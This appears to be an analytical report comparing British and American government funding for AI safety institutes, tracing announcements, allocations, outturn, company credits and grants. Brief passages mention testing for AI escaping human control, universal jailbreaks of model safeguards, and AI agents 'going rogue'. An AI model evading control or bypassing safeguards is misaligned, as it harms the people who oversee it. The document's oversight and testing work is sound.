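# Government funding for AI safety research: national commitments compared, and what they buy

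## What governments pay for when they fund AI safety

Government funding for AI safety pays for research into how advanced AI systems could cause harm, and for work to prevent that harm. Most of the bodies that receive it are new. The first of these opened in 2023, and Britain, the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan and Singapore now each have one. Ministers often say how much their country contributes, but the figures are hard to compare, partly because governments count different things as AI safety.

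"AI safety" has a wide and a narrow meaning. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, defines it as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological, social and economic harms. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, follows the American institute's narrower practice and limits the term to the risks of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or beyond the state of the art. A government that uses the wide definition can count much more of its spending as safety spending.

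### How the institutes arose

An AI safety institute, whatever its official name, is a state-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The first grew out of a British programme with other aims. In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said the money would go into public service procurement and infrastructure for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The investor Ian Hogarth became chair that June, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* said the taskforce, backed by the same £100 million, would "lead vital AI safety research". Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become an AI Safety Institute, and it did so in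 early November, during the first summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. At the same summit the United States launched its own institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to CSIS, Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an international network of institutes at a summit in Seoul that May. The network has ten members, counting the EU as one.

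The British institute took over only the taskforce's safety research. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building up British capability, stayed in the department. So the £100 million was never only for safety, although ministers cited all of it in the founding paper when they claimed that Britain was providing more funding for AI safety than any other country.

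Several AI safety bodies dropped "safety" from their names in 2025 and 2026. In February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI under both names). In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the change as a sign of an administration that puts innovation first. By October 2026 the US institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The international network dropped "safety" from its title in December 2025, and NIST's consortium of outside organisations did the same in May 2026.

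Some of this is a change in presentation. Kyle said that AISI's work "won't change". But in the same announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the institute would not focus on bias, although biased outputs had been on its list of things to evaluate in 2023. Funding for AISI in 2026 therefore does not pay for quite the same work as it did in 2023.

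### Four purchases

When people think of government spending on AI safety, most have in mind testing by state employees. AISI's founding plan covered four areas: capabilities that help someone do harm, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and signs that a system might escape human control. AISI does not pass or fail models, and it has no say over whether a company releases one. CAISSI's remit covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and assessments of rival countries' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can see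 what the underlying model can do.

In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, the then technology secretary Donelan (2023) gave two reasons for the state to test AI products that companies already test themselves. The companies' safety research follows no common standard of quality, and tests that bear on national security need very sensitive knowledge that governments hold. The founding paper added a third reason, that nobody outside the companies can verify their test results.

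Governments also pay for safety research through grants to universities, non-profits and firms, which do the work instead of the state. In 2023, British ministers set the condition that AISI's research should concentrate on work that others in academia or industry cannot or do not take forward. Economists use the term "additionality" for work that would not have happened without public money, and it is hard to check. The grants can also be hard to find in a budget. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* lists research and procurement contracts together on a single £60 million line in the British package of October 2026.

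A government can also pay for regulator capacity, which means the staff, skills, equipment and legal powers that a regulator has for its duties. The early institutes had almost none of these legal powers. Donelan wrote that AISI "is not a regulator", and *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarised a comparison of the first institutes that found very little regulatory authority in any of them. The EU AI Office is the exception, since it enforces the EU's AI Act and also represents the EU in the network. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, even argued that the office is not an AI safety institute. Comparing the office's start-up budget of €46.5 million with the American institute's early $10 million means comparing a body that enforces a law with one that could only ask companies to cooperate. The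 European money also came from existing budgets, so it did not increase EU spending.

The remaining category is computing power and access to models. AISI was to have priority on the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers with its own budget, so a comparison of institute budgets misses part of what Britain provides. Companies also contribute in kind, providing computing time, model access or staff instead of money. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million of model credits to a British biosecurity initiative. The companies set the price of their own models, so the £200 million presumably reflects what a customer would pay for the credits, which may be well above what it costs the companies to provide them.

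Access to models is the only item on this list that funding cannot guarantee. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the government replied that Britain has the best-funded institute in the world, that AISI continues to work closely with Anthropic, and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its release. This reply did not contradict the report. A month later the AI minister said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, but WAM's account of his speech, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), does not name them. The American agreements with developers are also voluntary, so the institutes in both countries have to request access that a regulator with the right legal powers could demand.

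### From announcement to outturn

Public money passes through several stages before anyone spends it, and figures for the same programme can differ a good deal between stages.

| Stage | Britain | United States | What the figure tells a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Press release or Budget speech | Agency release or president's budget request | What the government intends |
| Multi-year plan | Spending review settlement for a department | Authorisation, a law that permits spending up to a limit but provides no money | The ceiling |
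| Annual grant of money | Supply Estimates, which Parliament votes | Appropriation, a law that provides the money for a stated period | What the body may spend in that period |
| Outturn | The department's annual accounts | Figures for past years in later budget papers | What the body did spend |

In October 2026, the British government promised AISI an extra £120 million. CNA listed the money on 24 October as part of a package worth about £600 million, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) said the Chancellor would announce the following week. The Chancellor, John Healey, then announced the £120 million in the Budget, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported. Readers could easily count this single sum twice. CNA's list gives no years for the money, so they also could not tell from it whether AISI has £120 million more to spend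 next year or £30 million more in each of four years.

The £120 million is still a headline figure, announced before anyone has broken it down by year, purpose or source. Before it can be spent, the Treasury and a department must agree to include it in a multi-year budget, and Parliament must vote each year's share. AISI must then hire people and sign contracts. After the financial year ends, the accounts show the outturn, the amount actually spent. The amount can shrink without anyone breaking a promise. The Treasury may spread it over more years than readers assumed, part of it may replace money AISI would have received anyway, or AISI may not recruit fast enough to use it.

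In the United States, authorising a body and funding it take separate laws, so Congress can authorise a body and then give it no money. For this reason, when Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies wrote to Congress in October 2024, they asked for both legislation authorising the American institute "and the accompanying necessary resources". The Centre for Future Generations noted that the institute's funding depended each year on the makeup of Congress.

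Press releases nearly always report the amount announced, and nobody issues one for the outturn, which arrives a year or more later and may disappoint. Announcements also become more definite as other people repeat them. British ministers wrote in 2023 that AISI would get the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds". A year later the think tank's comparison table listed this as £100 million, "funding secured until 2030". The table omitted the condition and gave the initial £100 million in place of the yearly amount.

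Reorganisations make the last stage even harder to trace. In July 2026 the Prime Minister moved AISI to the Cabinet Office and divided the rest of its former department among other departments (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The move came partway through the British financial year, which runs from April to March, so AISI's outturn for 2026–27 may be split across more than one department's accounts.

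### From spending to less harm

Even when the money arrives, it reduces risk only if the institute hires able staff, the staff produce tests and research, developers or ministers change their decisions because of the results, and those changes prevent harm. The evidence is weaker for each successive step.

Hiring is the easiest effect of funding to observe, but a body's budget is a poor guide even to that. The Centre for Future Generations counted the days from the announcement of each body's senior leadership. The American institute, with $10 million, had a head of AI safety within 74 days. The EU AI Office, with a much larger start-up budget, still had no head for its AI safety unit and no chief scientist after 104. The comparison is a little unfair, since the office had a whole law to implement. Staff can also leave without the budget changing. In October 2026, the White House was planning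 to take three senior officials from CAISSI, according to a report in The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

Some programs leave more public evidence of their work than others. In December 2025, AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of testing. NIST's consortium grew from about 200 members to about 280, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

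It is hard to work out who caused a changed decision. According to the Trends Report, the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. AISI had been helping companies to strengthen those safeguards, and in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* the minister spoke of finding vulnerabilities and fixing them before wide use. The increase is decent evidence that safeguards improved, but much weaker evidence that AISI improved them, because the companies had their own reasons to strengthen them and their own staff working on it. Separating AISI's contribution would require a comparison with similar models that AISI had not worked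 on.

It is similarly hard to tell how much AISI influences ministers' decisions. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could outpace the ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed its uncertainty. The next day he read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The timing suggests that the letter influenced him, but he might have done the same without it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also mentions his calls that weekend with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline the week before.

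There is hardly any direct evidence about the final link, from better decisions to less harm. CSIS compares the institutes to the US agency that crash-tests cars, and the comparison is useful partly because it shows why the institutes' effect is hard to measure. Anyone can count road deaths before and after a change in car design. But the worst harms that AI safety institutes worry about have not happened, and nobody can tell a disaster that was prevented from one that was never going to occur. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI itself says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

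No single source covers the whole chain, so the case for or against this spending has to draw on several kinds of evidence. Budget records are the most reliable, but they show only who paid, how much and in which year. Published comparisons between countries can show relative scale if the figures come from the same stage and cover the same purchases. The Centre for Future Generations' figures, however, mix start-up grants, a single year's budget and, for Canada, a five-year allocation. Records of output (evaluations, papers, flaws that developers fixed) cover the middle of the chain, where it starts to become hard to assign credit.

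Further evidence has to come from other sources. Studies of public spending in fields with longer records can estimate additionality, the activity that would not have happened without the funding, and crowding out, where public money replaces other spending that would have happened anyway. It is debatable whether their results apply to a field this small and new. Economic models estimate how much a society should spend, given assumptions about the size of the risk and how far money reduces it. A good model also allows for absorptive capacity, the amount of extra money a field can use well before it runs short of people, equipment or good projects. Such a model can show what its assumptions imply, including whether a large budget would still make sense under more pessimistic ones, but not that the money already spent has made anyone safer.

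## What the British budget records show

Four figures appear repeatedly in accounts of AISI's funding: £100 million, £66 million, £240 million and £120 million. They cover different periods, and the Treasury did not specify a period when it announced the latest figure.

| Figure | Announced | Years covered | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | April 2023 | No yearly split | Start-up money for the whole taskforce, including work outside safety |
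| £66 million | 2025 | 2025–26 | Departmental allocation |
| £240 million | June 2025 | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Spending review settlement |
| £120 million | October 2026 | None stated | Budget announcement |

The £100 million is a poor starting point for a trend because it was not only for safety, and ministers gave no yearly figure when they promised funding in 2023 for the rest of the decade. In its research allocations for 2025–26, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent department, listed £66 million of "continued investment" in the institute.

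### A four-year plan that begins with a cut

In October 2025 the department published its planned research budgets to the end of the decade. It allocated AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The allocations for those four years make up the £240 million in the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at once.

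The £240 million comes to £60 million a year, which is £6 million, or about 9%, less than the £66 million for 2025–26. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy what about £57 million buys in 2026–27. DSIT explained in a footnote that the money was for "planned activity to maintain current operations". Most of the other bodies in the table did better. The budget of ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, was due to more than double, from £184 million to £400 million. Besides AISI's budget, only the British contribution to EU programmes was due to end the period below its 2025–26 level. DSIT attributed that fall mainly to the winding down of a temporary guarantee scheme and an automatic correction in Britain's favour.

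In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still advertised "£66m in funding per financial year". That was the figure for the financial year that ended in March, and the published plan for the new year was £60 million. The page was probably out of date, though the institute may have received extra funding.

The settlement runs for four years because the Treasury counts AISI as research, which is funded from capital budgets. The 2025 Spending Review fixed those budgets until 2029–30, but day-to-day budgets only until 2028–29, according to *R&D in the 2025 Spending Review* (2025), an analysis by CaSE, a group that campaigns for British science. The extra year takes AISI's funding to March 2030, close to the end of the decade that ministers had spoken of in 2023.

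The same £240 million is also counted in several larger headline figures. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, it was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's January 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy. Besides AISI's 12% share, that £2 billion had to pay for a twentyfold expansion of the public AI supercomputers and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies. Four months later, DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* included the £240 million again, so adding the action plan to the research budget would count AISI's funding twice.

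AISI also has priority access to computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. That figure is the value of machines it shares with other researchers, not a measure of how many hours AISI uses them. Adding it to AISI's budget would overstate the institute's funding.

### What AISI spent

All of these figures are planned spending. DSIT warned that its table was a guide and would "not necessarily reconcile to outturn data". It intended to move some money between years, take money from programmes that underspent, and put more into investments that were going well.

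AISI does not appear to have its own published line for outturn, meaning actual spending. Such a line would be in DSIT's annual accounts or its estimates memoranda, which explain to Parliament what the department is asking for and why. In its memorandum for the last revision of the 2025–26 budget, DSIT reported changes under broad headings such as "Science and Research". The Treasury had added £141 million of investment money to that heading during the year for Eutelsat, a satellite company. That addition alone was more than twice AISI's annual budget, so an underspend of a few million pounds at AISI would not show up in the heading's total.

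The records therefore show that DSIT planned to give AISI £66 million in 2025–26, but not that AISI spent that much, although people often treat the two as the same. AISI could have spent far less than its allocation without outsiders noticing. A parliamentary question could probably reveal the actual figure, since AISI was a directorate of DSIT and the department must know what its directorates spent.

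### The extra £120 million

HM Treasury announced "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI on 24 October 2026. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

In the same announcement, the Treasury gave periods for some of the money, but not for AISI's. An extra £23 million for the AI Economics Institute, which studies how AI affects jobs and growth, covers three years, and work on preparing the labour market for AI gets £10 million a year. Professional Security and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) both covered the AI measures item by item after the Budget of 28 October, and neither gives a period for AISI's money.

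The size of the annual increase depends on the period the money covers, which is not stated. If AISI gets the money in equal parts over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. Over five years, the increase would be £24 million a year. If the whole sum arrived in a single year, AISI's budget would triple for that year and then fall back, which would be awkward for an institute that depends on specialist staff. Three years seems the most likely period because the existing settlement ends in March 2030, but this is a guess.

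It is also unclear whether all of the £120 million is new. The Treasury called it additional, and techUK, which represents technology companies, wrote that the Budget "provides new money on AI security and cyber". techUK isn't neutral, because it had asked for more AISI funding in its Budget submission and was pleased to get it. But in the same sentence it said that the Budget repackaged existing money for quantum technology, so it was evidently distinguishing new money from old, which makes its remark about AI security more believable.

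AISI's increase was not necessarily new government spending. DSIT's plans of October 2025 gave details for £55.4 billion of a £58.5 billion research budget. The remaining £3.1 billion was for programmes that officials had not finalised. Part of AISI's increase could in principle have come from that £3.1 billion, though nothing published shows that it did.

The next table of allocations should make this easier to judge. By the time it is published, AISI's line will probably be in the Cabinet Office's tables. If all £120 million is additional to the earlier plan and reaches AISI by March 2030, the institute's total for the four years will rise from £240 million to £360 million. A smaller total would mean that some of the money was coming after March 2030 or was not additional.

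### The October package

The items with stated costs in the Treasury's October package of about £600 million add up to £621 million. The package also includes a new cyber security centre in Manchester, for which the Treasury gave no cost. How much of this counts as AI safety depends on whether the term covers only the risks of frontier models or harm from AI in general, so the table uses both definitions.

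| Item | £ million | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | No | Mostly |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | 65 | No | Partly |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | No | Mostly |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | No | Mostly |
| AI research and procurement scheme | 60 | Unclear | Partly |
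| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | No | No |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 | No | No |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | No | Yes |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | 18 | No | No |
| AI Challenge Prize | 15 | No | No |
| **Total** | **621** | | |

AISI's £120 million, 19% of the package, is the only item that clearly meets the narrow definition. The wide definition also includes the biosecurity, cyber and economics items, which brings the total to £438 million, or 71%. Counting all of the procurement scheme would be too generous, since it also buys AI products for health and social care, but doing so would bring the total to £498 million.

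Even £438 million is probably too high a figure for AI safety research. The biosecurity money will pay for detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments, all of which would be just as useful against a natural epidemic. The vulnerability centre will use AI to find weak points in critical infrastructure, which need fixing whether or not attackers use AI. A government could have funded most of this as health security or cyber security. AI strengthens the case for the work and is also the tool used to do it, but using AI to protect people doesn't make a project AI safety research. For comparisons with other countries, £120 million is the safer figure.

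The Budget four days later confirmed AISI's money and enlarged the package. techUK put the new total at more than £700 million, of which at least £415 million was for AI security. Nearly all of the increase was for work other than safety: £60 million for a Pathfinder Fund for AI work across government departments, and £20 million more for the procurement scheme. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) still gave the total as £600 million or more.

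Professional Security found two further sums in the Budget that are missing from techUK's list. The larger is £154 million to strengthen cyber defences, which may overlap with the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre. The other is £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, go rogue. Apart from AISI, this unit fits the narrow definition better than anything else in the Budget, and including it would bring the narrow total to £160 million. But it is closer to an emergency service than a research programme, so a strict count of research funding would leave it out.

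Figures taken from the press also need a currency check, because errors can easily carry over into tables of national spending. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026), an edition of a Bloomberg story, gives every amount in euros, but its conversion of 100 million to $134 million is only correct for pounds. ITPro gave the Sovereign AI Fund's £60 million as dollars in one place.

### Credits from the companies that AISI tests

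The £621 million excludes the £200 million that OpenAI and Anthropic offered, all of which goes to the new AI Biosecurity Lab rather than AISI. The Treasury described the offer as model credits, but the government's fuller description in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* also lists other kinds of support. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing time and credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide "up to" £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. The listed commitments include no cash from either company.

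AISI tests both companies' models, which raises a worry about its independence. Ministers now have a prominent new laboratory that relies on the goodwill of these two firms, while AISI is supposed to find fault with the firms' products and ministers decide whether to regulate them. Even if neither firm makes a threat, an official may word a critical finding less bluntly because the firms supply the lab.

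The credits also matter much more to the lab than to Anthropic. CNA reported that Anthropic had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year. Even at full price, £100 million of credits is about 1% of that, but it equals the entire public contribution to the lab. Anthropic would lose little by withdrawing its support, which the lab would struggle to replace. The lab may also stay dependent after the credits run out, because a lab that builds its tools around particular models must then pay for those models or rebuild the tools.

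The lab will be an independent non-profit, separate from AISI, that works to detect and counter biological threats. It won't evaluate its donors' models, and AISI's testers won't depend on the credits for their salaries or equipment. The lab will also work with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, so it isn't tied to a single supplier. The government also intends to bring in philanthropic money and has promised a scientific advisory committee drawn from academia, industry and charities.

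The lab's separate legal status addresses the worry about AISI's testers fairly well. It does less to address the worry about ministers, who sponsor the lab, fund AISI and decide on legislation. The government's description of the lab contains no rules for conflicts of interest. Such rules would be easy to write, and publishing them would address the objection better than the lab's legal status does.

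People also move between the companies and the government. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser, as Reid pointed out. Jade Leung moved the other way. She led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer, and in June 2026 AISI also listed her as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. A New York Times report, reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), described AISI's staff as alumni of OpenAI and Google. These ties should be disclosed, but they are weak evidence of bias, because it is hard to see where else a government would find people who know how these systems work.

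Britain depended on the companies before they offered any credits, because AISI needs access to their models, and the pressure to restrict that access may come from Washington. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a September 2026 Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published its article. Anthropic had earlier refused AISI access to a model, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already explained to a parliamentary committee in writing that the company had given no organisation outside the United States access to it. If these accounts are right, the refusals had little to do with Britain's own relations with the companies.

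### Grants to outside researchers

AISI and other public bodies also fund research outside government. These schemes are smaller than AISI's own budget, and their headline figures are even harder to add up.

The simplest commitments are two AISI grant programmes. The Systemic Safety Grants, worth £8.5 million, support research on protecting society and its essential services from the effects of AI, rather than on the models themselves. The Challenge Fund, worth £5 million, supports work such as preventing misuse of AI and protecting critical systems from failure. It pays up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, so it can support at least 25 projects. A £200,000 grant might pay for one or two researchers for a couple of years, but it would not pay for a new laboratory.

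ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme looks for ways to guarantee mathematically that an AI system will stay within set limits. It had a budget of £59 million when ARIA launched it in 2024, almost as much as AISI's planned budget for a year, although ARIA is spending the money over several years. DSIT plans to give ARIA £1.22 billion over four years but does not divide that sum by programme, so its plans would not show whether ARIA had expanded Safeguarded AI or cut it.

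The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in 2024, focuses mainly on national security and cyber defence. Sims reported in Security Matters magazine that it began with £8.22 million from central government and an invitation to industry to add more. Its partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute, two universities and AISI itself. Most of these already receive public money for other work. In 2024, for example, the Turing Institute received another £50 million over five years, according to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*. The £8.22 million therefore leaves out any staff time the partners contribute, but adding their whole budgets would distort the total far more.

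The Alignment Project is the hardest of these schemes to count. It funds research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave reliably as people intend. AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million, and by February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with 60 projects selected. If those 60 projects received the whole fund, they would get £450,000 each on average.

Only part of the £27 million is British government spending, because the project is a pooled fund run by AISI. British public money comes from AISI, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research. Canada's AI safety institute and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR also contribute, as do the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and several companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, which offered computing time. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, nearly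 half of the £12 million by which the fund grew. The remaining £21.4 million still includes the Canadian, philanthropic and other corporate contributions, so the British public share must be smaller than that, but it can't be calculated from the headline figure.

Pooling money is a sensible way to fund research because scientists can apply once instead of to each funder separately, and AISI can support more projects than it could with its own money alone. But the worry about independence applies more directly here than to the biosecurity lab, because companies whose models AISI tests are paying into a fund that AISI manages.

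Pooled funding can also be counted twice. If Britain reports the full £27 million and Canada reports its own contribution, the Canadian money appears in both countries' totals. Within Britain, adding the Alignment Project to ARIA's budget can also count money twice. The same may be true of AISI's budget, since DSIT's single line for the institute doesn't show whether the £60 million a year already includes its grants. AISI's website advertises "more than £15 million" in grants, which matches the Alignment Project's original size but is well below the current £40.5 million total for AISI's three schemes.

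## What the US budget records show

American budget papers are more detailed than British ones. In its 2027 request, NIST gives the number of reports it expects CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to publish, and the grade and salary of every person it wants to hire there. But Congress provides the money one year at a time, and often late. It passed the 2026 budget almost four months into the budget year, and in early December 2026 it still had not settled the 2027 budget.

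The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. Most records from 2026 use the centre's earlier name, CAISI.

### At most $10 million for 2026

President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 law that funds the Commerce Department on 23 January 2026. It gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, $1,847.1 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). In a statement published with the bill and quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, congressional negotiators instructed NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science, and allowed "up to $10,000,000" for expanding its AI efforts through CAISI. The $10 million is part of the $55 million, according to MeriTalk's *Congress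 Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*.

"No less than" sets a minimum for AI work across NIST, while "up to" sets a maximum for the centre's part of it. NIST could have followed both instructions by spending $60 million on AI and only $3 million of that at the centre. The rest of the money pays for guidelines, benchmarks, standards and other work elsewhere in the agency. Saying that the centre received $55 million therefore overstates its share by a factor of at least 5.5.

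Congress allowed the centre up to $10 million, so it is also slightly wrong to say that Congress gave it $10 million. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this mistake in April, when it and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators for a larger budget. Their letter (ARI, 2026) described the $10 million as "allocated" to the centre and left out "up to".

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives a slightly higher figure for the centre's existing budget, $11 million, and does not explain the extra $1 million there. The difference may come from elsewhere in NIST's AI programme, since Congress's figure was for an expansion of the centre's work and may not cover all of it. NIST could not have moved much more to the centre from other programmes during the year without asking Congress. MeriTalk reported that the bill stops agencies from cutting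 more than 5% of a programme's funding or staff without congressional approval.

### A quarter of the 2025 money left over

The submission also shows how much of its AI money NIST used, though only for the whole AI programme, not for the centre. It reports this as "obligations", meaning binding commitments to pay, such as signed contracts. Obligations are the closest figure in these records to the British outturn.

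In fiscal 2025, NIST had $51.0 million for AI and committed $38.2 million, or 75%. It committed about 97% of its quantum money and 98% of its biotechnology money. Vacant posts probably don't explain the gap, because all three programmes had the equivalent of about 83 full-time staff for every 100 posts. More likely, NIST was slow to sign AI contracts and grants, perhaps because the centre's name and priorities changed in June 2025.

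NIST kept the $12.8 million left over from 2025. For 2026, it planned to commit $70.0 million to AI, which is $14.0 million more than Congress appropriated for the year and close to the leftover amount added to that appropriation. The appropriations therefore give a fair idea of the total over two years but a poor idea of when NIST commits the money. One disrupted year shows that NIST's AI programme can fall behind its budget, but it is weak evidence that the programme would do so again with a larger one.

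### The request for 2027

The administration asked Congress to raise NIST's AI programme from $56 million to $73 million in fiscal 2027. Nearly all of the increase, $16.1 million, would go to CAISSI, bringing the centre's budget to $27 million. The rest of the AI programme would stay at about $45 million.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of June slides by NIST officials, shows the centre's budget growing by $17 million, from $11 million to $28 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, splits that $17 million into $16.053 million for the centre and $0.947 million to adjust the AI programme's existing budget, mostly for inflation. The slides seem to count both amounts as the centre's, so $27 million is the better figure for its new total.

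The figure of $11 million appears twice in the request, as the centre's existing budget and as the part of the increase that would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems. The committee's paper conflates the two when it describes the increase as including "a base of $11 million". The remaining $5 million of the increase is for research and published evaluations of frontier models, which NIST links to "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Some of this $5 million may go to work outside AI safety, depending on what the evaluations measure.

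The increase would pay for 34 new posts, including five AI research scientists, five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. All but three administrative staff would earn either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. NIST assumes the posts will take time to fill, so it budgets for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year.

| What the extra $16.1 million would buy | $ million |
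|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 5.1 |
| Research and development contracts | 3.0 |
| Other services from outside government | 2.1 |
| Communications and utilities | 1.9 |
| Equipment | 1.8 |
| Grants | 0.8 |
| Everything else | 1.3 |

The increase would mainly fund more testing by the government itself. Just under a third of the money would go to pay and benefits. Only 5% would go to grants, so university researchers would gain little unless they won some of the contracts.

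NIST expects the centre to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it, and twelve against five in 2029. Published reports are evidently a small part of the centre's work, given its more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so dividing the extra money by the extra reports, which gives about $4 million each in 2027, would not fairly measure their cost. The number of published reports is the only result for which the request sets a target, and Congress could not use it to judge the quality of the unpublished testing.

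### A larger centre in a smaller agency

The administration requested an increase for only one NIST programme, AI. It proposed cutting the agency as a whole by 54%, from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million.

That percentage makes the cut to NIST's own work look larger than it is. The 2026 budget included $663.2 million for local projects that members of Congress had chosen, and the administration left these out of its request. If these projects are excluded from the comparison, NIST's budget would fall by 28%. Much of that would come from closing a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers. The laboratories' budget would fall by 14%.

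| $ million | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, all funding | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
| NIST without local projects | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |
| Laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| AI programme | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 | No figure in NIST's slides |
| CAISSI | Not separate | Up to 10 (NIST: 11) | 27 | No figure in NIST's slides |

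The cuts to individual laboratory programmes total $145 million, about nine times what CAISSI would gain. Compared with the funding they need to keep up with costs, biotechnology would lose 35%, quantum science 32%, basic measurement science 21% and cybersecurity 5%.

Some of these cuts could affect CAISSI's work. Its remit includes biosecurity and cybersecurity, so NIST's biologists and cybersecurity researchers are obvious people for it to consult. The request would not remove any of their posts, but the biotechnology cuts would fall on contracts, grants, supplies and equipment, leaving staff with much less money for experiments. The budget figures don't show how much CAISSI relies on the other laboratories, so it is unclear whether the cuts would weaken it.

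The request is also a poor guide to what Congress will do. For 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research outside medicine, by about 57%. Congress cut it by nearly 4%, as MeriTalk reported, and gave NIST more money instead of less.

### Two draft budgets and a stopgap

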